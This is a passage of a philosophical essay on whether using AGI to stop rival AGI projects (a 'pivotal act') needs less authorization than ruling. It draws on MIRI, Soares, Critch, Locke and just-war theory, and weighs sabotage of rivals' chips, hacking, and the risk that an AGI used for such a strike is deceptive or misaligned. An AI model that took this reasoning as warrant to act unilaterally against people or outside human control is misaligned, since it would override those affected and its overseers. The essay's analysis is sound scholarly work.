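# Does stopping others from building dangerous AGI need less authorization than ruling?

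## The question and the background it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some writers on AI risk think the first such systems could kill everyone, and a few have concluded that somebody may have to stop the people trying to build them, even if they object. That raises an old question in political philosophy about whose permission this would require, and how much.

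The answer may depend on what the actor does afterwards. Suppose a laboratory that already has a safe AGI uses it to wreck the specialised chips in every rival data centre, then stands down and keeps no power over anyone. This is a *preventive intervention*, in which the actor stops others' dangerous AGI projects and claims no further power over them. If the laboratory instead spends forty years inspecting data centres and wrecking new ones to keep its ban in force, that is *standing enforcement*. If it goes on to decide how people will live in the centuries to come, what governments they will have and who may settle other planets, that is *world-shaping*. The *weaker-authorization claim* is that a preventive intervention needs less authorization than standing enforcement or world-shaping.

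### Why AGI projects might endanger people outside them

The worry begins with the view that AGI would lead fairly soon to artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far more capable than any person or organization. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, points out that the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, whereas developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips.

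Such a system would be dangerous if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost, or never. For this to happen, an AI would need the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. According to the report, AI systems in February 2026 showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low for loss of control.

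If the danger is real, it threatens people who took no part in the project and may never have heard of it, and one developer's caution does not protect them from other developers. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch sets out an argument he had heard from dozens of people. Its first step is that AGI could cause human extinction unless its builders align it very carefully. The second is that if the first group to succeed builds a safe AGI but allows other projects to continue, one of those will probably build an unsafe one eventually. The argument concludes that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepts the first two steps but rejects the conclusion, mainly because AI companies are the wrong people to do it. Critch would also reword the second step so that "the world", rather than "the group", allows the other projects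 to continue. Saying that the group allows them treats it as responsible for everybody's AGI projects, much as a police force is responsible for the roads.

### The acute risk period and the pivotal act

The *acute risk period* is the time during which some actor could cause a global catastrophe by building unsafe AGI. MIRI (2017) placed it in a longer sequence, reasoning backwards from a good long-run future. Nobody knows much about what such a future looks like, and anyone who rushed to fix one in place would probably make catastrophic mistakes, so humanity needs a stable period in which to learn and think. The acute risk period has to end first, because people cannot think well about irreversible choices while a catastrophe may be months away. MIRI expected that ending it would take new technology, and that the most likely source was an AGI restricted to a fairly small set of concrete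 scientific and engineering tasks, with only the capabilities it needed for them. A follow-up note, *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, explains that the sequence describes what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, though some readers had taken it for MIRI's own plan.

MIRI also said that a project would need tight security, closed research, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good, enough resources and a heavy emphasis on alignment before it could do this adequately. In the discussion under *Two clarifications*, a member of MIRI explained that the commitment to the common good included moral humility, meaning not rushing to carry out every idea that sounds good. These are all standards of competence and character, and none of them requires permission from anyone outside the project.

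From here on, a *pivotal act* means an action that ends the acute risk period, usually imagined as carried out with powerful AI. Writers on AI risk disagree about the term. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, described it in 2015 in *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. At first "pivotal" covered any event, good or bad, that would make a large difference a billion years later, which left researchers without a clear word for the good events alone. Usage had shifted by late 2021, and the revised entry defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Yudkowsky deliberately guarded the definition because he expected people to be tempted to stretch it to cover any work slightly relevant to the long-term future. A limited AGI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising qualifies, but curing cancer does not.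 Yudkowsky added that the prevention would ideally be temporary and the collateral damage acceptable. Raising human intelligence far above its present maximum also qualifies, and it need not involve forcing anyone to stop anything. A unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies is a borderline case.

The definition sorts actions by the size of their effects, so prevention and world government appear close together on the same page. It does not address who may perform those actions.

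Usage has still drifted further. On the forum LessWrong, Raemon complained in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022) that people were using "pivotal act" for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One reply conceded that a delay could count if somebody also had a way to turn the extra years into a lasting solution. Another recommended dropping the term because it nudges people toward single heroic actions, whereas engineers make a nuclear power plant safe mostly by adding many layers of precautions. Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* similarly proposes that many people and institutions bring about the change through many acts. The disagreement matters for authorization because anyone who only delays AGI must either intervene again when the time runs out, perhaps repeatedly, or let the danger return.

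### Justification, authorization and legitimacy

Discussions of pivotal acts often conflate three things that are distinct in an everyday case. Suppose a passer-by takes the car keys from someone who is too drunk to drive. The passer-by has a *justification*, a sufficient moral reason for the act that would apply equally to anyone else there.

The passer-by lacks *authorization*, which is permission that a particular actor receives from the people affected or from a body entitled to give it. The driver could have authorized a friend earlier in the evening by telling them to take the keys if necessary. A legislature authorizes police officers by passing a law that lets them stop cars and test drivers' breath.

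*Legitimacy* is an actor's standing to exercise power over others, as distinct from the merits of any single act. A legitimate police force can set up checkpoints, keep records of offenders and expect drivers to pull over before they know whether the stop is justified.

Any one of these can exist without the others. An officer at a lawful checkpoint who insists on completing the test while a passenger bleeds to death has authorization but no justification. A military junta's police may have no legitimacy, yet an officer who takes a drunk's keys does nothing wrong by taking them. Suppose our passer-by comes back the next evening with a barrier and tests everyone who leaves the bar. This could well save lives, but most people would still ask who had put this person in charge, and the number of lives saved doesn't answer that question.

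### Soares's proposal

Nate Soares kept hearing this kind of objection to pivotal acts, from people who asked whether a small part of humanity should get so much control over the future. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied in October 2022 in *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future*. He argued that a healthy and competent worldwide collaboration would ideally steer the transition to AGI, but since there is none, the task of preventing a catastrophe falls to "whoever happens to find themselves at ground zero".

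Soares agrees with the objectors that a small group should not decide directly how the future goes, and considers this morally imperative. If the Romans had been able to fix their morals in place for the next two thousand years, the result would have been a tragedy, and Soares thinks the same is true of any modern nation, government or corporation. So the group that acts should first stabilize the situation, making no lasting decisions until nobody is about to destroy the world with AGI. It should then hand the larger question back to "some healthy process" that leaves room for moral growth.

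Soares expects people with that much power to hand it back, because anyone able to solve alignment well enough to end the danger must be unusually competent and sane, and such people also tend to see why they should not impose their own morals. The serious alignment researchers Soares knows of are all trying to avoid imposing theirs. This prediction may be right about that particular group, but it does less to answer the objection that they might keep the power, because those who ask for authorization usually want a safeguard that will still work if the powerful turn out worse than their friends expected.

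One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of the post, denied that there is any neutral procedure for passing on the future. Some moral views will fare better under one process and some under another, so the people who choose the process influence the result. The reader accepted this and wanted only that they choose well. But if the point is sound, handing over the future itself shapes the world a little, and nobody can fully meet the aim to "decide nothing lasting".

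The other dispute, among readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, was about time. Rob Bensinger, who had helped to edit the post, expected AI to go from matching the best human scientists to outclassing them within about one year, or five at most, which would rule out decades of consensus-building. A reader replied that states can move faster than that. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in August 1968 and governments signed the convention in 1972; New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty, took about two years. The disagreement bears directly on authorization because a passer-by who could have called the police in time has a weaker excuse for acting alone.

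Soares has since emphasized government action. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, the host, Jon Bateman, summarized Soares's position as a call for a binding international freeze on most advanced AI research. The book's website offers *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* for major governments that want to prevent anyone from building ASI. Such a treaty would have the consent of the states that signed it, and it would be a case of standing enforcement because it would have to stay in force. The 2022 essay concerns the harder situation in which no such treaty exists and somebody has the means to act anyway.

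### The argument in four steps

Soares does not use the word "authorization". The account below reconstructs what would have to be true for the 2022 reply to succeed.

1. Anyone may stop a grave and unjust danger to others, without holding any office.
2. Ruling people requires more than that: a ruler needs an authorization that a rescuer can do without.
3. An actor can stop others' dangerous AGI projects without ruling anyone.
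4. Therefore stopping those projects needs less authorization than ruling does.

The argument also depends on the unstated premise that AGI projects are a grave and unjust danger in the sense of step 1. Anyone can see that the driver is drunk, but experts disagree about whether AGI projects are such a danger, and most of the people who run them are breaking no law.

"Less authorization" is ambiguous too. It could mean consent from fewer people, or permission for a narrower set of acts or a shorter time. It could also mean no prior permission, which is the passer-by's situation and seems to be what Soares has in mind for whoever is at ground zero. Someone might accept the conclusion in one of the weaker senses but reject it in the strongest.

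The next section, on the right to stop a danger without holding office, covers step 1, the unstated step that goes with it, and Critch's objection to AI companies being the ones who act. The reasons for step 2 come after that. Step 3 needs the most testing. It depends on what it would take in practice to keep AGI from being built, including whether a single act could be enough; on whether anyone can design an AI guardian that prevents and does nothing else; and on how past interventions with limited aims turned out. The legal limits on temporary power matter for step 4, because the difference between a small authorization and a large one is only worth drawing if the small one stays small.

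## The right to stop a danger without holding office

By John Locke's reasoning, a passer-by who takes a drunk's car keys is using a right that would exist even without a government. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke imagined people in a state of nature, with no common authority over them, and argued that they would still have a duty not to harm one another's life, health, liberty or possessions. He reasoned that this duty would be useless if nobody could enforce it, and that among equals nobody has a better claim to enforce it than anybody else, so everyone may enforce it. Locke called this right the executive power of the law of nature.

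Locke's power to enforce the law of nature covers more than self-defence. He holds that an offender endangers the whole species, so anyone may "restrain, or where it is necessary, destroy things noxious" to mankind. A machine that might kill everybody plausibly counts as noxious. But the enforcer may act only against someone who has broken the law of nature, and a developer who takes every known precaution isn't obviously an offender. The enforcer may also inflict only what is proportionate to the offence and serves reparation or restraint.

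Locke expected readers to find the doctrine strange, so he defended it by pointing out that a state punishes visiting foreigners for crimes they commit there, although they never accepted the authority of its legislature. He concluded that the state's magistrates must be using a power that every human being has. The argument applies to AGI projects in other countries, whose developers never accepted the laws of the people they endanger.

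Locke conceded that people judge badly in their own case because they favour themselves and their friends, and he thought civil government was the remedy. He wrote that anyone who joins a commonwealth therefore gives up the power to punish on private judgment whenever they can appeal to a magistrate. This counts heavily against a company disabling a competitor in the same country. It counts much less against a government facing a foreign project, since Locke thought the rulers of independent states were still in a state of nature with one another. Even in that state, an enforcer who judges wrongly must answer to the rest of mankind, whereas a laboratory whose AGI can disable every rival might not have to answer to anyone.

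### War without special authority

Philosophers of war have revived the idea without Locke's theology. Jonathan Parry's *Just War Theory, Legitimate Authority, and Irregular Belligerency* (2015) lists the six conditions that traditional just war theory sets for going to war: a just cause, right intentions, proportionality, last resort, a reasonable prospect of success, and a legitimate authority. In practice, that authority has usually been a state. Jeff McMahan, Cécile Fabre and Helen Frowe, the best-known defenders of a view called reductivism, would drop the authority condition.

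Parry (2017), in *Legitimate Authority and the Ethics of War*, divides their view into two theses. The continuity thesis holds that the same moral principles govern violence in war and everywhere else, so a uniform or a declaration of war does not change them. The content thesis holds that harming people without their consent can be justified in only two ways. One is *liability to defensive harm*, which means that a person has lost, through their own conduct, the right not to be harmed in defence of those they threaten. The other is a *lesser-evil justification*, which permits infringing the rights of someone who has not lost them, because doing so prevents a much greater harm.

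Neither justification depends on who acts. If an attacker is liable, any capable person with suitable motives may stop the attack. Fabre concludes that even disorganized groups and single individuals can have a right to go to war. A group's size and organization matter only because they improve its chance of success.

So reductivism supports step 1 of the argument, that anyone may stop a grave and unjust danger, but it makes step 2, that ruling takes more authorization, harder to defend. McMahan holds that acting for a government never gives a person more permission to harm others. On this view, if a laboratory isn't liable to have its chips wrecked, and wrecking them isn't the lesser evil, then even a unanimous vote of the United Nations Security Council wouldn't make it right. A reductivist who thinks that rulers need more authorization than rescuers has to explain the difference by something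 other than the rulers' office.

### Huemer's lifeboat

In *The Problem of Political Authority* (quoted on Econlib), the philosopher Michael Huemer imagines a lifeboat that will sink unless the passengers bail, but they refuse. One of them has a gun. Huemer accepts that this passenger may point it at the others and order them to bail, although nobody has put the gunman in charge.

The permission is "highly specific and content-dependent". The gunman needs a plan that is correct, or at least well justified, and its expected benefits must be very large and much larger than its expected harms. Ordering people to scoop water into the boat would be wrong because it makes things worse. Making them pray to Poseidon would be useless, and making them give $50 to the gunman's friend Sally has nothing to do with the emergency. In an essay for Cato Unbound, Huemer adds that someone who has used coercion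 to prevent a disaster may not keep coercing people beyond the minimum needed to prevent it.

The sinking boat argument supports the weaker-authorization claim more directly than any other. The danger justifies the gunman's order to bail, but not a later order about where to sail or who gets the dry seat. The gunman would need some other basis for those orders, and Huemer thinks few would suffice. Huemer rejects the social contract because he never agreed to one. He also rejects majority rule, because a five-to-three vote among your friends to rob you wouldn't make the robbery permissible. He does accept that real contracts bind. On these premises, the gunman needs nobody's permission to save the boat but would need every passenger's actual agreement to govern it.

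The lifeboat is an easier case than AGI because everyone aboard can see the water. Huemer requires the gunman's belief to be well justified, but he doesn't require the passengers to agree with it. Somebody who stops an AGI project therefore needs evidence that meets that standard even while many informed people remain unconvinced. Huemer also admits, in a comment under the Econlib article, that he has no precise account of when a harm is large enough to override a right.

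Huemer's limit also sets no end date for coercion. If nobody can plug the leak, the passengers may have to bail at gunpoint until they reach land. The lifeboat example rules out using the gun to collect $50 for Sally, but it could justify a good deal of standing enforcement.

### A project with a 10% chance of catastrophe

To test these conditions, suppose that an AGI project, if it continues, has a 10% chance of killing all roughly eight billion people alive, and that another laboratory has an AGI that can wreck the project's chips without physically injuring anyone. The project's expected death toll is 800 million. The people who stand to lose from the strike are the developers, their staff, and bystanders who depend on the same computers.

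The developers don't mean to hurt anybody, so their liability depends on what makes an unintended threat unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes a case that philosophers use to debate this. A driver maintains her car and drives carefully, but she loses control through no fault of her own and will kill a pedestrian unless the pedestrian blows up the car with her inside.

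If only blameworthy people are liable to defensive harm, a careful driver whose car threatens a pedestrian isn't liable. McMahan thinks she is, because she chose to drive knowing that driving can kill. When such a gamble goes wrong, he thinks it is fairer for the gambler to suffer than for someone who never gambled. Judith Jarvis Thomson would also hold the driver liable, but regardless of responsibility, because she will violate the pedestrian's right not to be killed unless she is stopped. Jonathan Quong disagrees with both. He argues that careful driving does so much good overall that nobody has a right that others refrain from it, so the driver threatens no right and isn't liable.

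On most of these views, AGI developers would be more clearly liable to defensive harm than the driver. Quong's exemption applies only to a practice whose benefits justify its risks, and it would take extraordinary benefits to justify a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. McMahan's critics object that taking a tiny, ordinary risk is too minor to make somebody liable to be killed, but the developers are taking a large risk and stand to lose only hardware. They also can't easily say that they didn't foresee the danger. In *Morally permissible risk imposition and liability to defensive harm*, Burri (2020) proposes that an activity is foreseeably risky if a person may do it only while observing certain duties of care. A laboratory that publishes a safety framework has more or less conceded that its work requires such care.

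The developers' best defence is that they had no acceptable alternative. They may believe that someone more reckless will build AGI first unless careful people do, and that they therefore have a duty to build it. Several philosophers doubt that people forfeit rights by doing what they have a duty to do given their evidence, because they weren't free to decline as a gambler is. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, uses the term "minimally responsible" threateners for people who bear some responsibility for a wrongful threat, but not enough to be blamed. They include people who are justified but mistaken in believing that a risky activity will do no wrongful harm. If such developers aren't liable to defensive harm, a laboratory that stops them must justify doing so as the lesser evil, and it then owes them compensation for their chips.

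The 10% figure creates a further difficulty, since nine in ten such projects would have hurt nobody. The encyclopedia also describes a homeowner who hears that a murderer has escaped, sees his face at her door and takes aim, but the man is the murderer's innocent twin, whose car has broken down. Her mistake is reasonable, yet on McMahan's view she is the one who is liable, and the twin may shoot her. A laboratory that wrecked a harmless project might be in her position. One reply is that exposing people to a 10% risk of death wrongs them however things turn out. A prisoner facing five riflemen, only one of whom has live rounds, may surely shoot any of them to escape. But developers, unlike the riflemen, are trying to build something useful, not to kill anyone. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that they are liable to lose their hardware.

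#### The staff

An AGI project also employs people who order the cables, run the payroll and test the models for safety. Their distance from the final act doesn't obviously excuse them. If one person makes arrows, another poisons them and a third shoots them at a victim, most people think the victim may defend herself against any of the three. Making only a small contribution doesn't clearly excuse them either. The encyclopedia describes a case in which 110 people each pour a litre of water into a bath to help drown somebody, though 100 litres would be enough. None of them makes a difference, yet it seems that the victim may kill one of them to escape.

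Applied consistently, this reasoning makes a great many people liable. The philosopher Seth Lazar describes this problem in war in another entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If slight responsibility is enough to make someone liable, taxpayers and voters become legitimate targets along with soldiers, but if liability requires a lot of responsibility, many soldiers are immune. For an AGI project, the low standard would include the chip manufacturer, the electricity company and perhaps every paying subscriber, while the high one might exempt most of the employees. The choice of standard matters less when a strike would put staff out of work than when it could kill a night technician standing beside the machines. Anyone planning the second kind of strike needs an answer to Lazar's problem, and philosophers haven't agreed on one.

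#### The bystanders

A hospital that keeps its patient records in the same data centre has threatened nobody. Harming it therefore requires a lesser-evil justification, which means the good achieved must far exceed the harm. If the action would prevent 800 million expected deaths, even thousands of deaths from failed hospital systems might be justified. Even then, the hospital keeps its rights, and most philosophers would say it has a claim to compensation.

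Sparing bystanders can also make a strike more harmful to its targets. McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, argues that a defender should break an attacker's arm rather than do a smaller injury to an innocent bystander. By that reasoning, the intervening laboratory should destroy an expensive cluster that only the AGI project uses rather than disrupt a shared network, even if that would do more damage in total.

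Philosophers also disagree about whether the bystanders may fight back. In the case they discuss, an engineer is about to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one workman, who can save himself only by killing her. Quong thinks he may kill her in self-defence, at least where this doesn't stop her from saving the five. Frowe thinks he may not, and that he may not even block the trolley harmlessly if he could. If Quong is right, people could be justified in using force to protect their computers from a laboratory that was justified in attacking them. One advantage of authorization is that it removes this permission. Drivers, for example, may not use force against an officer at a lawful checkpoint.

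### Necessity and the chance of success

A defender must choose the least harmful means that will stop the threat, giving less weight to harms to liable people. Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* lists forms of sabotage that include mass-media campaigns to get competitors shut down legally, hacking, and tiny robots that seek out AI hardware. The robots would be unnecessary if a media campaign would work. But a defender doesn't always have to choose a gentler method that is less likely to succeed. In the encyclopedia's example, a victim who has a 90% chance of surviving by killing the attacker doesn't have to break the attacker's arm instead if that gives only a 10% chance, but may have to if it gives a 70% chance. Similarly, a strike would be hard to defend if a treaty had a 70% chance of stopping the project.

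The treaty's chances depend partly on what the laboratory did earlier. Suppose a victim destroys his own Taser, so that shooting his attacker is the only defence left. The philosopher Jonas Haeg argues that this history doesn't count against the victim if the attacker is culpable, but makes force harder to justify if the person threatening him isn't to blame. Careful AGI developers would be threatening others without being to blame. A laboratory that had joined the race, lobbied against regulation and then found that only sabotage remained would therefore have a weaker case than one that had spent those years trying to make sabotage unnecessary.

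Whether a strike is proportionate depends partly on how likely it is to succeed. In the entry on war, Lazar recommends comparing expected harms, which are harms weighted by their probability, and including the chance that an action fails. If the strike has a 50% chance of ending the danger, it saves 400 million lives in expectation, not 800 million. Critch points out that an AGI told to carry out the strike could be deceptive or misaligned. If this adds a 5% chance that everyone dies, the expected gain disappears. Breaking even isn't enough, since most of those extra deaths would be of people who aren't liable. Someone who thinks killing one innocent person is justified only if it saves at least five others would have to keep the added risk below 1%.

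Because the stakes are enormous on both sides of the calculation, an estimate that is wrong by a few percentage points can reverse the answer.

### Threats that are probable, unintended and not imminent

The law usually lets people defend themselves only against an imminent attack. An AGI project may be years from doing any harm, no one intends the harm, and it will probably never happen, but none of these facts rules out defensive force in principle. Lazar's use of expected harm addresses the low probability. On intention, Peter Vallentyne argues in *Enforcement Rights Against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion* that people may use force even against someone who wrongs them through a fully reasonable mistake, provided the force reduces the harm, is no greater than reasonably necessary and is proportionate.

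Imminence matters mainly as evidence that defensive force is necessary. While an attack is distant, there is usually time to try something else or to discover that it was never coming. But there is no reason to wait when waiting would make defence impossible. Someone who is being slowly poisoned, for example, needn't wait for the fatal meal before acting. MIRI's fear about AGI is of this kind, since there may be no way to stop a superintelligence once it exists.

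Governments have used similar reasoning to justify wars. Lazar grants that attacking long before an enemy is ready could in principle be a last resort, but says that people nearly always overestimate what force will achieve and overlook its side effects. He would therefore keep the legal restrictions on preventive war, which he thinks should deter wars like the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane have proposed rules for preventive force, which belong with the legal limits on temporary power.

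A distant threat can justify defensive action, but the people who judge such threats have a poor record. It would help if someone other than the would-be defender checked the judgment, but then the defender would again need some form of authorization.

### The consent of the people defended

Parry thinks reductivists have overlooked the role of the victim's consent in ordinary defensive cases. In one case, Angela attacks Vicky without justification. Rachel could stop her, but Vicky knows what she is doing and tells Rachel not to intervene. It seems wrong for Rachel to intervene, even though Angela is still liable to defensive force. Rachel lacks the standing to use that force because the interests at stake are Vicky's. If that is right, private defence already contains something like an authority condition, since defenders need the consent of the people they defend, or at least need those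 people not to refuse.

Most people have never asked anyone to protect them from AGI, but they have never refused such protection either. Requiring positive consent would therefore rule out almost all defenders, while treating silence as enough would allow almost anyone who wants to act to do so.

Lazar's *Authorization and The Morality of War* (2016) treats authorization as something to weigh. Fighting for a community without its permission has a moral downside, which counts against the war's proportionality. Lazar explains in the encyclopedia that a government going to war uses the community's resources and name and exposes it to risks. Permission also lets those who fight act on reasons that belong to the community's members. A government can fight to protect its citizens' interest in governing themselves only if they have authorized the war, because an unauthorized war goes against that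 same interest.

The wrong of acting without permission seems unlikely to settle the AGI case by itself, since it would hardly outweigh 400 million lives if a strike really saved that many in expectation. Lazar's point about reasons does more to limit the justifications a laboratory can give. If it acts without authorization, it may still claim to be saving lives, but it can't claim to be defending humanity's right to choose its own future, because it has made one of the largest choices without asking.

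Reductivists answer that permission doesn't make a cause just. The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* recounts McMahan's reply to David Estlund, who had argued that soldiers can reasonably trust a democracy's decision to fight. McMahan replies that the United States has robust democratic institutions but goes to war more often than any other democracy, and he sees no procedural guarantee that its wars will be just. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a vote proves a war right, but a procedure can improve decisions without guaranteeing that they are just. Parry's 2015 paper suggests that requiring institutions to deliberate makes war less rash and helps keep private interests from driving it. An AI company deciding whether to destroy its competitors would benefit from both effects.

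The philosopher Jordy Rocheleau argues that using force requires authorization, but he allows for institutions that fail. In his view, the Security Council should regulate force between states. If it doesn't act, a lower authority may authorize force instead, and each step down needs its own justification. Under this rule, the Council's inaction alone wouldn't give a company the right to act. The company would also have to explain why a coalition, a regional body and its own government couldn't act instead.

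### When the beneficiaries are everyone

A single victim can say yes or no, but members of a group disagree, so somebody has to decide whose answers count. Parry gives the example of a vote on capping footballers' pay, in which fans of the richest clubs would reject the cap, fans of all the clubs together would pass it, and the British public might reject it. Theorists of humanitarian intervention have tried several ways of deciding who gets a say. Letting every citizen vote includes the people committing the crimes, while letting only the victims decide excludes neighbours who may face stray bombs and refugees, as well as the taxpayers who fund the operation.

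These groups overlap almost completely in the case of AGI. The developers are creating the danger, but they would die with everyone else. Every bystander is a potential victim of both the project and the AGI that somebody uses to stop it. Some potential victims also want the project to continue. A person dying of a disease that AGI might cure could reasonably prefer a 10% risk of catastrophe to a year without AGI.

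Majority rule, the seemingly natural way to settle this, gives strange results in small cases. Suppose kidnappers are torturing ten members of a religious group, and a sniper could free them. Eight refuse rescue because they are committed to nonviolence, but two want it. Parry thinks the sniper may shoot, because the eight can decline protection for themselves but not for the other two. Many philosophers conclude that one willing victim is enough. Among eight billion people, at least one will always be willing, so this consent requirement would never prevent anyone from intervening.

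Parry develops a stronger version in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*. If a victim validly refuses protection, the defender can no longer count the benefit to that victim when justifying harm to innocent people. Suppose an attacker is sawing through the cable of a lift with five people in it, and the only way to stop the attack will also kill a bystander. If saving five lives justifies that death but saving four doesn't, a valid refusal by one of the five makes the rescue impermissible.

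The same arithmetic applies to the whole world. Suppose that a strike on the AGI project would certainly end the danger but would start a war expected to kill 100 million innocent people. At five to one, the strike has to save 500 million people. It saves 800 million if everyone's benefit counts, so it passes. If three and a half billion people refuse, their share of the benefit no longer counts, the total falls to 450 million and the strike fails. If the strike were expected to kill only ten thousand people, it would pass even if almost everyone in the world refused. On Parry's view, then, the need for consent grows with the harm an intervention does to outsiders. A strike that harmed few outsiders could go ahead despite widespread opposition, which many people will find too permissive.

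Parry gives some reasons to ask for more consent than this. Defensive wars often protect collective goods, such as territory and self-determination, and a collective procedure like a vote seems appropriate for these. They also endanger the people they are meant to help, who should have some say in whether the aim is worth the risk. Both reasons apply when a laboratory releases an AGI in everybody's defence. But the developers of the original project didn't ask the world's permission to endanger it either, and if the people who want AGI can veto a rescue, they can impose a 10% chance of death on everyone who doesn't want it. Neither acting nor declining to act can get unanimous consent, so either choice will override somebody.

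### Critch on who should hold the means

In the essay, Critch agrees that humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. These would be useful if an AGI escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country were building one unsafely. But Critch thinks it is a bad idea for the teams developing AGI to be the ones who plan to build such weapons, a separate proposal that readers tend to confuse with the first.

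Most of Critch's reasons concern how the plan increases the danger that is supposed to justify it, even before anybody uses the weapons. If a company intends to disable its competitors, they have reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong and hurt them. They respond by racing harder and taking more risks. Inside the company, staff who must see the rest of the world as an adversary come to distrust colleagues who don't, and once they have a powerful system, they feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

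As an alternative, Critch suggests that companies demonstrate surprising capabilities to influential outsiders well before AGI arrives, so that the outsiders can help regulate it. The first version of the essay spoke of "legitimate" global regulation. After a reader complained that the word blurred several objections together, Critch replaced it with a phrase about "a broader base of consensual actors". In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch admits that involving more people requires more coordination, but expects it to lead to less extreme risk-taking.

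The commenters who disagreed didn't much like unilateral action either. One accepted all of Critch's warnings about it but thought his argument missed the point, because people who contemplate pivotal acts expect the United Nations and everyone else to do nothing. This reader wrote, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan". On that view, telling a laboratory to leave the job to somebody else is like telling the passer-by to leave the drunk to the police when there are no police.

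The reply is persuasive if the prediction is right, and Locke would probably have accepted it, since he removed the private right to punish only where people can appeal to a magistrate. But it suits a passer-by, who meets the drunk by chance and has a minute to decide, better than a company. A company that plans for years to disable its rivals has time to show governments its evidence and ask them to act. If they refuse, the company may still believe it would be right to go ahead, but it can't claim that it had no authority to appeal to.

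## Why ruling is thought to need more authorization

Huemer's gunman is justified in making the passengers bail, but not in going on to run the boat. Step 2 of the argument generalizes from this case that a ruler needs an authorization that a rescuer doesn't. To test this step, we need to know what rulers claim that rescuers don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three meanings of political authority: moral justification for coercing people, the ability to impose duties on them, and a right to rule them. The gunman has the first while the boat is sinking, whereas governments usually claim all three.

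### Five features of a ruler's authority

In *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013), Huemer finds five features in the usual idea of a government's authority. One is *generality*, meaning that it covers nearly all citizens. A strike on data centres coerces only the people who own or use the chips, but a ban on building AGI is more general than any national law, because it has to bind everyone on Earth who could break it.

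*Particularity* ties a government's authority to its own territory. France, for example, may tax people in Lyon but not in Osaka. An actor that stops AGI projects everywhere lacks this feature only because it acts across more territory than a government does, which is hardly a reason to require less authorization.

*Content-independence* matters more. Huemer (2025) explains in *An Introduction to the Problem of Authority* that people who believe in authority think citizens have some obligation to obey even a mistaken rule, just because the government made it, though they can allow exceptions for rules that go too far. A rescuer's orders create no such obligation, because the gunman's order to bail water is justified only to the extent that bailing is.

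A standing ban needs some content-independence, which means that people are expected to obey it because it is the rule. Suppose it forbids training any AI model with more than 10²⁵ computational operations. Nobody can show that this is exactly the right threshold, and a laboratory might have good evidence that its own training run, 1% over the line, is harmless. An enforcer with only a rescuer's rights would have to let that run go ahead. To stop it anyway, because exempting everyone who can argue well would undermine the threshold, an enforcer has to ask people to obey a rule that may be wrong in their case.

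*Comprehensiveness* means that the government may regulate many kinds of activity. Huemer argues that the need to prevent disaster can't justify such broad authority. In the Cato Unbound essay, he grants for the sake of argument that society would collapse into violence without laws against theft and assault, then asks how that could justify fixing wages or sending rockets to Mars. This objection has less force against an AGI ban, which regulates one activity, than against world-shaping, which would need authority over almost everything.

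The last feature, *supremacy*, means that nobody else may command the government or do what it does. Huemer thinks that good consequences can't justify this either, since anyone else who could achieve them would be equally justified in acting, just as any passenger on the lifeboat could have been justified in holding the gun. But a laboratory that wrecks its rivals' chips and keeps its own AGI would be unlikely to accept the same treatment from a second laboratory that considered it the greater danger. In *Michael Huemer Responds to Critics, Part 1*, Huemer describes authority as placing one agent above the others. The owner of the only working AGI would in fact hold that position, even if it claimed no right to it.

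So a single strike involves little of what a ruler claims, apart from this de facto supremacy. A standing ban has only one rule, but it involves generality, content-independence and probably supremacy.

The philosopher Christopher Morris thinks Huemer focuses too much on coercion. In *Michael Huemer on the State’s Political Authority*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Morris imagines a state whose laws are all good and whose subjects are informed and rational enough to comply without any threat of punishment. He thinks this state would have authority even though it never coerces anyone, because its commands create obligations. If Morris is right, a strike is very different from ruling, because it destroys chips without commanding anyone.

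Even a threat needn't involve authority. *What's the Problem with Political Authority?* (Maring 2016) discusses Estlund's example of a dictator's spoilt child who orders a minister out of the palace. The dictator will brutalize the population if the minister stays, so the minister ought to leave, but only to protect the population. A machine that did the same harm would create the same reason. Similarly, "stop training or we will wreck your cluster" gives a laboratory a reason to stop without giving the speaker any right to be obeyed.

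This supports the idea that rescuing and ruling differ in kind, but it doesn't show that the rescuer needs less authorization, because someone can also bomb a city without commanding anybody.

### Rescue as the basis of a state

In *Is There a Duty to Obey the Law?* (2005), Christopher Wellman and John Simmons disagree about whether a duty to rescue could justify a whole government. Wellman argues that it can. He begins with the uncomfortable thought that a state essentially holds a gun to its constituents' heads and demands some of their wealth. He defends this coercion on the grounds that everyone has a duty to carry out easy rescues and that life without a state would be perilous. In his view, rescuing one's compatriots from that peril is a shared task, and each person does their fair share by obeying the law. He argues in stages because showing that a state may coerce people doesn't show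 that they have a duty to obey.

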